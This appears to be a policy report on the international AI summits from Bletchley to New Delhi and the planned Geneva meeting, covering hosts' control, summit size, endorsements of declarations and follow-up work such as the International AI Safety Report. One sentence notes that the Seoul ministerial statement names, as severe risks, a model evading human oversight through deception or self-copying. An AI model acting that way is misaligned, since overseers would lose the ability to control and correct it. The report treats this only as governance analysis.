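The host cannot make anyone attend. A week before Bletchley, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, had only just confirmed, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, still had not, according to the Institute for Government. Clifford recalled that contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce was weekly at first and then daily. He regarded the United States as the key player outside China. A summit on frontier AI would have been hard to take seriously without the government that oversees most of the leading companies, so the British organisers had good reason to care what the US government thought of their plans.

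The host cannot control what guests say. In Paris, Vance used his speech to attack European regulation of technology, just before von der Leyen was due to speak.

The same constraint applies to the joint text. The host can write whatever draft it likes, but the governments it most wants to sign have the most power to weaken it. Britain got China and the United States to endorse one declaration, but Clifford admitted that it had to stay "relatively high-level" for both to sign. France accepted a wider range of subjects and lost the signatures of the United States and Britain.

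Earlier promises restrain a host less. Mian told MPs that Britain had "set a lot of the tram lines" by going first, but France did not follow them at the next full summit. Promises have had more effect when someone other than the host did the work. A week before the Paris summit, Bengio's team published the scientific report promised at Bletchley, although the French showed little interest. The hosts could still decide how much attention the report got. It was discussed in "a back room", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defence and security think tank.

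The next host's wishes also limit the current host, though this limit is the hardest to observe. India co-chaired the Paris summit, where France emphasized including developing countries. That was an Indian priority, but France wanted a large and inclusive summit anyway, so India's influence is difficult to separate from French intentions. A host depends more clearly on its successor for its results to last, because the successor may not value them, as Britain found within months.

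### Company safety frameworks in Paris

A strong practical argument for host control is that leaders work harder on a summit they can shape. Mian told MPs that Sunak and Donelan had both "dedicated a massive amount of time" to Bletchley. Sunak also gave a major speech on the subject and put up with criticism from his own party over China. Macron brought several dozen heads of state to Paris. Both men would probably have done less for an agenda written by an office abroad. Seoul, which began as a review of the British agenda, drew fewer governments, but South Korea had only six months to prepare, which may explain the difference just as well.

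The counterargument is that a host can drop work it does not value, as happened in Paris with the safety frameworks. In these documents, a company sets out how it will identify severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Leading AI companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks by the French summit, so Paris was the natural place to go through them. The French programme included no follow-up with the companies, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Some participating organisations hurriedly arranged their own presentations in hotels around the city.

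CSIS found that many of the companies had kept their promise and written their frameworks without any help from the French programme. But the summit lost a public occasion on which companies would have had to explain their frameworks to governments, and on which a company without one would have stood out. France was not solely responsible. The companies that appeared on the main stage talked about innovation and new products, and CSIS mentions none that presented its framework there. Few companies will volunteer for scrutiny in front of ministers unless the host asks them to.

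However, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, welcomed the end of the term "AI safety", which it said had always been about machines escaping human control. It argued that policymakers found this idea embarrassing but kept the term because it was vague enough to also cover real risks to national security and cybersecurity. But that is a reason to find a better word for those risks, and the frameworks dealt with some of them, including the use of models in cyberattacks. Dropping the follow-up removed the practical part of the subject as well as the part the critics disliked.

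The effort leaders put in does not justify the omission either. Macron's investors and fellow heads of state came for a broad summit on opportunity, and a session on the frameworks would have fitted under the existing theme of trust without deterring any of them. Freedom to choose the theme probably helps win a leader's commitment, but it is much less clear that a leader also needs the freedom to leave out a review that companies had been told to expect. South Korea and Britain, which had secured the promise in Seoul, were both represented at the Paris summit, but neither had the right to add an item to the French programme.

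## How does the size and format of a summit affect what it can do?

About 150 people attended the first AI summit, a two-day meeting at Bletchley Park. The fourth lasted five days and was open to the general public. The smaller meetings produced more specific promises, while the larger ones attracted more governments and more investment. But the hosts and the political climate also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size.

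| Summit | Countries represented | People attending | Days | Restricted sessions | Open sessions | Exhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, plus the EU | About 150 delegates | 2 | Roundtables without press; prime minister's small group | None in the programme | None in the programme |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 on the official list | No headcount; 50 governments and organisations listed | 2 | Leaders' video call; ministers' meeting | Expert sessions of a side forum, streamed online | None in the programme |
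| Paris, 2025 | About 100 | More than 1,000 from companies and civil society, plus government delegations | 2, or 6 with the science days and cultural weekend | Main summit, with limited access | More than 100 side events, some for particular groups | Art exhibitions at the cultural weekend |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 90 endorsed the declaration | Delegates and members of the public | 5 | Leaders' day, closed to civil society | Summit open to the general public | Yes |

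### What the attendance figures count

These figures measure different things. The UK government described the 150 people at Bletchley as "representatives", meaning people invited from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A month before the event, Clifford had announced about 100 guests, and CSIS later described that number as a cap. Either the guest list grew in the last weeks or the 150 includes people who accompanied the main guests.

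The organisers of the Paris summit counted representatives of nearly 100 countries and, separately, more than 1,000 people from the private sector and civil society, according to China Daily (2025). CSIS's figure of 1,000 includes several dozen heads of state. The summit's final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, mentions participants from "over 100 countries". The science days before the summit drew more than 3,800 participants, according to Digicontacts. Adding them would bring the total for the week close to 5,000, but many of them probably never entered the Grand Palais, where the leaders met.

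Sources give different country counts for the Seoul summit, and there is no official headcount. The UK government's list of participants has 20 governments, three multilateral bodies and 27 companies, institutes and other organisations. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported 19 countries, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the hosts had invited about 30 to the ministers' session. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement, so at least seven governments endorsed it without appearing on the UK list. Similarly, the Japanese ministry noted that Australia joined the leaders' declaration but not the leaders' session.

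The number of endorsements is therefore a poor guide to attendance. More than 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Hickok and colleagues, but more or fewer may have sent delegations. Any total for New Delhi that includes visitors to the exhibition would also be of little use for comparison with Bletchley's 150, because a student who spends an hour at the stands would count the same as a minister who attends for two days. The student might even count twice if the organisers recorded visits.

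### Two days at Bletchley, two sessions at Seoul

The British hosts held a broad meeting on the first day and a narrow one on the second. The first day began with a plenary, followed by two rounds of four parallel roundtables. The first round covered risks. In the second, according to the UK government, delegates discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. If all 150 delegates took part, the tables averaged fewer than 40 people.

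The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables but published summaries. Clifford said afterwards that the participants had a range of opinions and asked the AI companies some "tough questions", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The Dutch digital minister also described the discussions to reporters.

On the second day, Sunak planned to lead two sessions while Donelan led a meeting of the other ministers. His first session was about international priorities for the next five years. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN as expected to attend it in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video. The companies joined for the second session.

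The Seoul summit reversed the order. The leaders met first, by video, from 8:30 to 10 p.m. Korean time, which was the middle of the day in London and early morning in Washington. The ministers met in person the next afternoon for three hours and twenty minutes at a government research institute, according to the timetable in The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

According to the UK government, the ministers had one session on AI safety and another on problems such as energy use, the labour market and disinformation. If everyone on the official list had attended and spoken for equally long, each would have had four minutes. That is enough time to read out a position but not to negotiate one, so officials must have settled nearly all of the ministers' statement beforehand.

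South Korea also held a day-long side forum, with a high-level roundtable in the morning and expert sessions in the afternoon that anyone could watch on YouTube. This gave the public some access without adding people to the ministers' meeting.

### A week in Paris and five days in New Delhi

The Paris events ran for six days. They began with two days of scientific meetings at the Institut Polytechnique, followed by a weekend of exhibitions and art installations. On Monday 10 February, government officials, executives, researchers, artists and journalists attended a forum in the Grand Palais. The leaders held their plenary on Tuesday. According to the French foreign ministry, more than 100 other events took place that same day, including a Business Day for companies and investors at Station F. Attendees therefore had to choose between hearing the heads of state and meeting investors. Hickok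 and colleagues found that civil society groups were included in the French working groups but had only limited access to the main summit.

India opened its summit more widely, accrediting sessions run by civil society groups, making some of them part of the main programme and admitting the general public. The organisations of Hickok and colleagues ran a side event for more than 400 people, well over twice the official attendance of the Bletchley summit.

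Civil society groups could attend most of the week, but the organisers did not admit them on the day Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Security may have been the reason. Hickok and colleagues also found little connection between the civil society discussions and governments' decisions. They compare the summits to trade shows for displaying industrial strength.

### Why a closed room might help, and whom it leaves out

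The main argument for a small closed meeting is that participants can speak more freely. A minister who proposes something on camera may have to defend it at home. At Bletchley, participants suggested that governments might treat some models as dangerous until developers proved them safe, that testing should begin while a model is still in training, and that AI used in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". Several wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The British chair's summary records these proposals without naming who made them.

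The proposals were much bolder than anything the governments endorsed, which suggests that the format encouraged frankness. But the participants made no decisions on the proposals and agreed only to return to them at later summits.

A small meeting should also make bargaining easier, but the closed sessions at Bletchley are unlikely to have done this for the declaration, because governments agreed the text on the first day, after weeks of contact between officials. A short guest list more plausibly helps before the summit, when the host has fewer governments to consult and each of them has fewer objections from others to accommodate. A host could probably get much of this benefit by negotiating a text with a small group and then holding a large event, provided that the other guests did not insist on reopening the text.

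A small summit leaves out most countries. The 28 at Bletchley were about a seventh of the UN's membership. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government replied in effect that the endorsing governments represented the leaders in AI development and most of the world's population and economy. This was correct, since the list included China, India and the United States. It is a fairly good defence of a meeting about testing frontier models, because few countries have companies that build them, but it would be a weak one for a meeting about access to AI, where the absent countries have the most to gain or lose.

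Small and partly virtual events also attract less notice. Before the Seoul summit, The Asia Business Daily expected it to get relatively little attention, because much of it was online and a full summit in France would follow. A policy head at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had decided to skip Seoul and concentrate on Paris.

### What a large event brings, and what it crowds out

A large summit gives leaders a reason to attend and companies an occasion to make announcements. After Macron presented the French investment commitments, von der Leyen announced a €200 billion investment fund for European AI, according to RUSI. Even the American and British refusal to endorse the final text "did little to dim enthusiasm", Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). The investment totals probably overstate what the summit achieved, because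 companies plan data centres over years and some of the projects would have gone ahead without it.

Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the most senior people from governments and companies cannot engage deeply with several subjects at one meeting, so they either give each a little attention or neglect some altogether. Velasco also expects leaders to skip a summit that offers nothing distinctive, because they have plenty of other invitations, including the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and three other yearly events that focus on AI or have it on the agenda.

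Paris fits this prediction only in part. Organisers did neglect some subjects, notably the safety of advanced AI, and delegates had far more sessions than they could attend. But limited attention explains only why some subjects had to lose out, and France chose which ones. According to RUSI, the opening speech dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and discussion of present-day harms was also muted. A smaller summit with the same organisers might well have neglected the same subjects.

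Far more leaders attended the broad summit than attended Bletchley, contrary to Velasco's worry about a series without a clear focus. Heads of government may find it easier to justify attending a summit about investment and growth than a technical discussion of risk. But the discussion loses depth, which attendance figures don't measure.

### Does size explain the results?

The results seem at first to match the theory. The small summits at Bletchley and Seoul produced the promises on model testing and company safety frameworks, while Paris and New Delhi produced broad declarations and investment pledges.

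Velasco and colleagues attribute the summits' early achievements partly to their format. They also point out that the early hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later hosts might lack, which is another possible explanation for the same results. Britain and South Korea wanted safety commitments and worked to get them, whereas France and India had other priorities. The US government also changed between Seoul and Paris. Scale, host and politics all changed within nine months, and four summits are too few to separate their effects.

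Comparing the Paris and New Delhi summits helps a little, because both were large and took place under the same American administration. The United States, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so a large number of governments does not in itself prevent agreement, though CSIS's view is that it made consensus harder in Paris. Large numbers may instead lead to statements that require nothing of anyone. The Indian declaration is consistent with that, but the British and Korean declarations, which came from smaller summits, were no more binding.

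The other comparison is between larger and smaller meetings at the same summit, which had the same host and political circumstances. At Bletchley, all 28 countries agreed on general principles, while Sunak's smaller group agreed that governments would test specific companies' models. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration, which came with a statement on cooperation in AI safety science. More than twice as many endorsed the ministers' statement, and the ministers' meeting covered a wider range of social and economic problems.

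This is the best evidence that smaller groups can agree on more specific things, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because the hosts chose the smaller groups for political closeness. China attended neither Sunak's session nor the Seoul leaders' session, which CSIS notes was by design. Ten governments that distrusted one another might have agreed on less than 28 friendly ones. Hosts also do not have to choose one size for the whole event, since Britain held a broad and a narrow meeting within two days. Velasco and colleagues would make this kind of division permanent, with separate tracks.

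Who attends a summit may matter as much as how many attend. Velasco argues that a forum made up mainly of states, such as the G7, could not have produced the companies' commitments at Seoul. Many executives also came to Paris, but nobody there asked them for new safety promises on that scale. Such an agreement seems to require companies to be present, but it also requires a host that wants one.

### What Switzerland has announced for Geneva

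The Geneva summit will return to two days, but at a venue suited to a large event, the Palexpo exhibition and conference centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications expects governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society to take part. The summit will run alongside AI for Good, the yearly conference of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), and PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, according to a listing by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. AI for Good had more than 100 demonstrations of AI and robotics in 2026, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). Switzerland can therefore have an exhibition close by without paying for its own, but the overlap will make it harder to establish how many people came for the summit.

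Much of the open discussion is meant to happen earlier, at the Road to Geneva events. Organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. According to Netzwoche, one was the business forum in Bern in September 2026 where Rösti spoke. If useful proposals emerge from these events, the two days in June could go to governments and the people who can make commitments for companies. Hickok and colleagues would object to such a strict separation. They want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together, because outside groups could speak on panels at earlier summits but had little influence over decisions.

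Switzerland has not announced whether there will be a closed session. The official releases of August 2026 contain no plan for one, give no expected attendance, and leave open whether the main participants will be heads of government or ministers. The Swiss departments had recommended a ministers' summit, but the Swiss Federal Council now calls it only "high-level". A closed session for ministers would need little more than a room and an agreed subject, while one for heads of government would need much more security.

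## Who signs what, and what does a signature mean?

Governments endorsed two main texts at the Seoul summit and one at each of the other three summits. No two of these five texts have the same list of endorsers. China, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed the first and latest texts, but China endorsed neither Seoul text, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris statement.

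| Text | Endorsers, with date of the count | Notable absentees | Strongest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023; 29 countries since 23 October 2024 | Russia | To "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier AI risks, and to support an international network of safety research |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024 | China, India | To support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes |
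| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, 22 May 2024 | China, Brazil | To work on thresholds for severe risk, with the aim of having proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 11 February 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | To start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both already agreed at the UN |
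| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD (a UN fund for agriculture), after 24 February 2026 | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye | To work to "foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity |

The hosts used different words for joining a summit statement, though the choice of word has no legal effect. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the names follow the phrase "The countries represented were", as if attending and endorsing were the same act. At Seoul, the endorsers named themselves in the opening sentences of both the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). France listed "signatory countries", and India listed "endorsing" ones.

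Sources differ slightly on how many signed the Paris declaration. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) and the Prime Minister of Canada give the same 58 countries and two organisations. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The Law Gazette reported 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union, apparently counting the two organisations twice.

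Most of the growth from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris came from EU members signing individually. Only six did so at Bletchley, whereas all 27 did in Paris, and the EU itself endorsed both texts. Excluding EU members, the number of countries rose from 22 at Bletchley to 31 in Paris and 63 in New Delhi. The largest increase therefore came at the New Delhi summit, and most of the newcomers were from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

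### How a text gets its names

The host drafts a text and circulates it, sherpas and other officials ask for changes, and each government decides whether to add its name. The EU's internal papers show these steps most clearly, because the European Commission seeks the member states' approval before endorsing even a non-binding text.

The EU's approval process for the Paris summit took eleven weeks. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it meant to endorse the summit's statements, and the member states authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. National officials discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025, and the Commission submitted a final version, revised to reflect their comments, on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure*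 (2025) records that all the member states had voted in favour by 6 February, four days before the summit.

The French hosts apparently kept editing after that. In the version the EU circulated on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the governments "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the text published on 11 February, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums. This small change made the text vaguer about governance after 27 governments had approved the earlier wording.

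India finished its text earlier. The EU's member states received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the leaders met. The published declaration differs from that draft only in small spelling and grammar corrections. The copy of 13 February, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), still has the placeholders A, B and C where the endorsing countries would be listed. The heads of state who gathered in New Delhi could add their countries' names but could no longer change the wording.

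No government can veto a summit text, because governments don't vote on it. A government that objects can try to persuade the host, and if that fails, it can endorse the text anyway or stay out. None of the five texts records a reservation by an individual country. Before Paris, Italy wanted to decide later whether to join the new public-interest AI platform, because too few details were available. It voted for the Paris statement in the EU Council and put its reservation in the Council's minutes.

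A large country can still come close to having a veto if the host badly wants its signature, but the host decides whether to give a country that power and can decide differently for each country.

Governments can also join after the summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, five months after it had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul. India's late additions came within days. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February 2026, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Bangladesh probably joined first, because the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists it without the other two. Colombia must have joined last, because it appears only in the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' list.

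A government can join late with very little effort, but it then has no influence on the wording. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a small country that could not spare officials for months of drafting, particularly when signing commits it to so little.

### China in Seoul, the United States and Britain in Paris

China took part in the ministers' session in Seoul but did not endorse the statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments present. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported on the day that China had attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreement. China's absence from the leaders' declaration is less informative, because the hosts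 had not invited it to that session.

The ministers' statement was more detailed than the Bletchley text that China had endorsed six months earlier. It describes abilities that could make a model a severe risk, such as helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by deception or by copying itself. China may have disliked that detail or the prominent role for national AI safety institutes, or it may have had reasons unrelated to the wording. China stayed in the series and endorsed the next two texts.

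The American and British refusals in Paris attracted far more attention. The US government did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, though Vance's warning against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025) suggests one. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, wrote that the British government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security.

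Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Both British complaints have some basis in the text. The hosts had just deleted the line about mapping AI governance, and a footnote in the Élysée version limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI. But these are complaints about omissions, and a government can usually endorse a text that omits something it cares about. Britain may also have refused partly to avoid splitting from its closest ally, the United States, which refused too.

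Four other governments that had endorsed both the Bletchley text and the Seoul ministers' statement were missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Their absence made no headlines. A missing name can mean that a government refused, sent nobody, or had an approval procedure that took too long, and the published lists do not show which.

All but Türkiye returned to the list in New Delhi, as did the United States and Britain. The New Delhi list also includes pairs of governments that agree on very little, such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

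### Smaller groups around the main text

A government that doesn't sign the declaration can still join other projects at the same summit. Britain did so in Paris, where it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to Twycross. Diplomats use the term "variable geometry" for an arrangement in which different groups of participants join different texts or projects.

At Bletchley, the British hosts introduced an agreement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, together with leading AI companies. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers back to the testing agreement. For six months, the series had something close to a fixed inner group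 that built on its own earlier work. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions that group.

France built its groups around projects. It led the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI with two UN agencies. The coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and only ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The main statement also announced the public-interest AI platform that Italy was cautious about. Sixty signatories signed that announcement, but a footnote names only nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

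A reader of the French text can therefore work out who was initially responsible for the platform. This is harder with the New Delhi declaration, which does not name the members of any of the nine initiatives and guides it mentions. These include the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a collection of tools called the Trusted AI Commons and a network of scientific institutions. A government could endorse the declaration and have nothing further to do with any of the nine.

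Variable geometry allows willing governments to go ahead without waiting for the rest. It works best when the list of governments in the smaller group is public, because other governments then know whom to ask about progress. But a host can also announce many projects in a widely endorsed text and use the long list of names to make each project look better supported than it is.

### Do more names mean weaker promises?

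The political scientist Arild Underdal argued in 1980 that when every party has to agree, the result can't be more ambitious than the least willing party will accept. He called this the law of the least ambitious programme. Suppose the most reluctant of ten governments would accept a text of strength 1 at most, the next a text of strength 2, and so on up to 10. If all ten must agree, the text can't be stronger than 1, but if each can choose whether to sign, the host can write a text of strength 7 and still get four signatures.

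Opt-in signing therefore frees the host from Underdal's law only if the host accepts fewer signatories. A host that wants everyone to sign is again limited to strength 1, even though no rule requires unanimity.

The American political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument in the 1990s. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. They expected agreements that include everyone from the start to be shallower than ones that a few committed governments begin and others join later.

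The wording of the summit texts fits this expectation. In the Bletchley text, 28 countries use "resolve" four times, to say they will work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a research network and keep up a global dialogue. In the New Delhi declaration, 90 countries never "resolve" to do anything. They "take note" six times and "recognize" six times, and their firmest commitment is to "advancing our shared aspirations". The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text, counting "risks" and "risk-based", and once in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

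The Bletchley promises are weaker than their verbs suggest, however. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", but each would judge for itself what was appropriate. They also left countries free to classify risks according to national circumstances. "Resolve" is a firmer statement of intent than "take note", but a government could have kept most of the Bletchley resolutions just by attending the next meeting.

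The number of signatories also cannot explain the whole decline, because the hosts' aims and the American government changed as well. India wanted a text about access to AI and its economic benefits, and would probably have written a similar text for only 28 countries.

Paris offers a rough test of whether the least willing government holds a text back. If it does, the others should be able to agree on something stronger without it. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, yet the text was not much stronger than the Indian one that followed. The Paris statement's main collective promise, to set up a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, repeats what governments had already agreed at the United Nations, so it has almost no depth by the measure of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. One explanation is that France had fixed nearly all the wording before it knew who would refuse to sign. Another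 is that many of the 58 signatories did not want a stronger text either.

Paris also shows a weakness in the example with ten governments, which puts them all on a single scale from weak to strong. Britain said the statement was too thin on governance and security, while Vance's speech suggests that the United States feared too much regulation. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign and made the United States even less willing to. CSIS also concluded that the two countries had declined to sign for very different reasons.

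Seoul fits the theory poorly. The ten countries at the leaders' session promised mainly to support AI safety institutes and to "strive" for cooperation between them. The larger group of 27 at the ministers' session went further. They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe, and set the French summit as the deadline for proposals. This is the only promise in the five main texts for which governments set themselves a deadline. The leaders may have left the detail to their ministers, in which case the size of the group mattered less than the kind of official attending.

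Even this promise is weaker than its publicity suggested. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", so a government could miss the deadline without breaking its word.

Endorsers can also read their own aims into a loosely worded text. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the endorsement as reaffirming a commitment to stronger global AI governance, although the word "governance" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. The Commission was describing its own policy, which the declaration was broad enough not to contradict.

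### When a great power stays out

The best argument for letting governments opt in is that France could publish the Paris statement despite American opposition. In a body that works by consensus, the United States could have blocked the statement or forced France to negotiate until it accepted the text. France published it on the summit's last day with 60 signatories, including China, India and every EU member. The two governments that refused to sign also lost nothing. They had no organisation to leave or dues to withhold, and a year later they endorsed the next text without having to explain their return.

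This makes the series hard for any one government to break, but it also means refusing to sign has few consequences for the country or the host. If American objections had threatened to leave France with no statement at all, both sides would have had more reason to look for wording they could accept, and Britain's two complaints might have received a proper answer. It is doubtful that the result would have been better, since Underdal's law suggests it would have been even weaker.

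The larger problem is that no fixed group is answerable for what the texts contain. Ninety-eight countries have endorsed at least one of the five, and 19 have endorsed all of them, excluding the Seoul leaders' declaration, which was open only to a small group. The 19 include New Zealand, which was added late to the Bletchley list, but not the United States, China or Britain.

In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to produce thresholds for the Paris summit. Six of the 27 did not sign the Paris statement, including the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 37 had never endorsed the promise. Those 37 had no particular duty to ask about it, and those that had made it no longer had a meeting of their own. The Paris statement commends the Seoul summit and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but it does not mention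 thresholds.

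## What carries over from one summit to the next?

Ministers in Seoul agreed to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but no organisation had the job of reminding them. Other work from the same summits has lasted longer, either because an institution employs people to continue it or because those who promised it had a public deadline. A secretariat would normally provide both the staff and the reminders. The summit series gets some of each from projects that governments, companies and foundations run separately.

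| Project | Begun | Who does the work | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Independent writers, with staff in London and Montreal | Two versions planned for 2024; later full edition timed before New Delhi |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul, May 2024 | Each company that signed | Before the Paris summit |
| Network of AI safety institutes | San Francisco, November 2024, after a text endorsed in Seoul | Institutes of nine countries and the EU | None |
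| Public-interest AI platform | Paris, February 2025 | Nine founding governments and their partners | None in the summit statement |
| Nine voluntary initiatives and guides | New Delhi, February 2026 | Not named in the declaration | None in the declaration |

### The International AI Safety Report

The "State of the Science" report that governments supported at Bletchley Park is now the International AI Safety Report. It reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can manage those risks. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025 (UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The second edition came out in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

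The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the project's rules, which give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate advisers to a panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. If the advisers disagree, the chair looks for a consensus and makes the decision if there isn't one. An adviser who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government therefore can't block a finding, but it can put its dissent on record. None of the summit declarations has recorded a country's dissent.

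The project has its own secretariat, which recruits writers, convenes the panel, collates its comments and has to deliver the work on time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 14 people in the secretariat. Nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a Montreal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. Thirteen of the 14 had also worked on an update four months earlier. Clifford, by comparison, was due to leave government little more than a week after Bletchley.

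Britain appears to pay most of the cost. It commissioned the work, employs most of the secretariat and owns the copyright, although anyone may reuse the text under an open licence. Neither the rules nor the list of contributors includes a budget or shows who pays the writers and the staff in Montreal.

Governments have nominated advisers from different backgrounds. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* lists the advisers as of July 2025, including Canada's chief science adviser, a Brazilian computer science professor, a senior Sony executive from Japan and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The advisers are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. Switzerland's adviser was an official in its economics and education department, so the department leading the Geneva summit had a colleague elsewhere in government who knew the project.

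The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit. In July 2025, after three summits, the panel still consisted of nominees from the 30 countries that Britain had invited to the small 2023 summit at Bletchley, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Only governments with an adviser on the panel can comment on the drafts, and at least 61 of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have none.

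The panel list in the second edition still includes China but omits the United States. The secretariat and writers finished the report without American support, though that support would have given it more weight in Washington.

The report also did not depend on the French hosts, who had relegated its first edition to a back room in Paris. Eight months after that summit, the team published the first of two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Bengio wrote in the foreword that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The second update followed in November. No summit was due until February, so the team was by then working to its own schedule.

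The Indian hosts received the second edition more warmly, at least in writing. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword calling safety and security "critical priorities" as AI systems grow more capable. His British counterpart wrote that the report would be showcased in New Delhi. Yet the declaration from that summit does not contain the word "safety". The report's staff can give a host evidence, and even get a minister to write a foreword, but they cannot make the host use that evidence in the text that governments endorse.

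A third edition is uncertain. The 2024 rules covered only the two versions of the first report, and under them the secretariat was to "explore options" for continuing. The forewords to the second edition contain no promise of another. If the team keeps to its yearly pattern, the next would appear in early 2027, several months before the Geneva summit.

The decision on the International AI Safety Report's future probably depends more on the British government than on the Swiss hosts. There are reasons for optimism, because the report survived Britain's change of government in July 2024 and Britain's refusal to endorse the Paris statement. The report also relies heavily on Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for its content. He also co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The second edition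 dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid overlapping with that panel.

### What happened to the companies' promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The British government had added more names to its official list by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. That list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), now has 20 companies.

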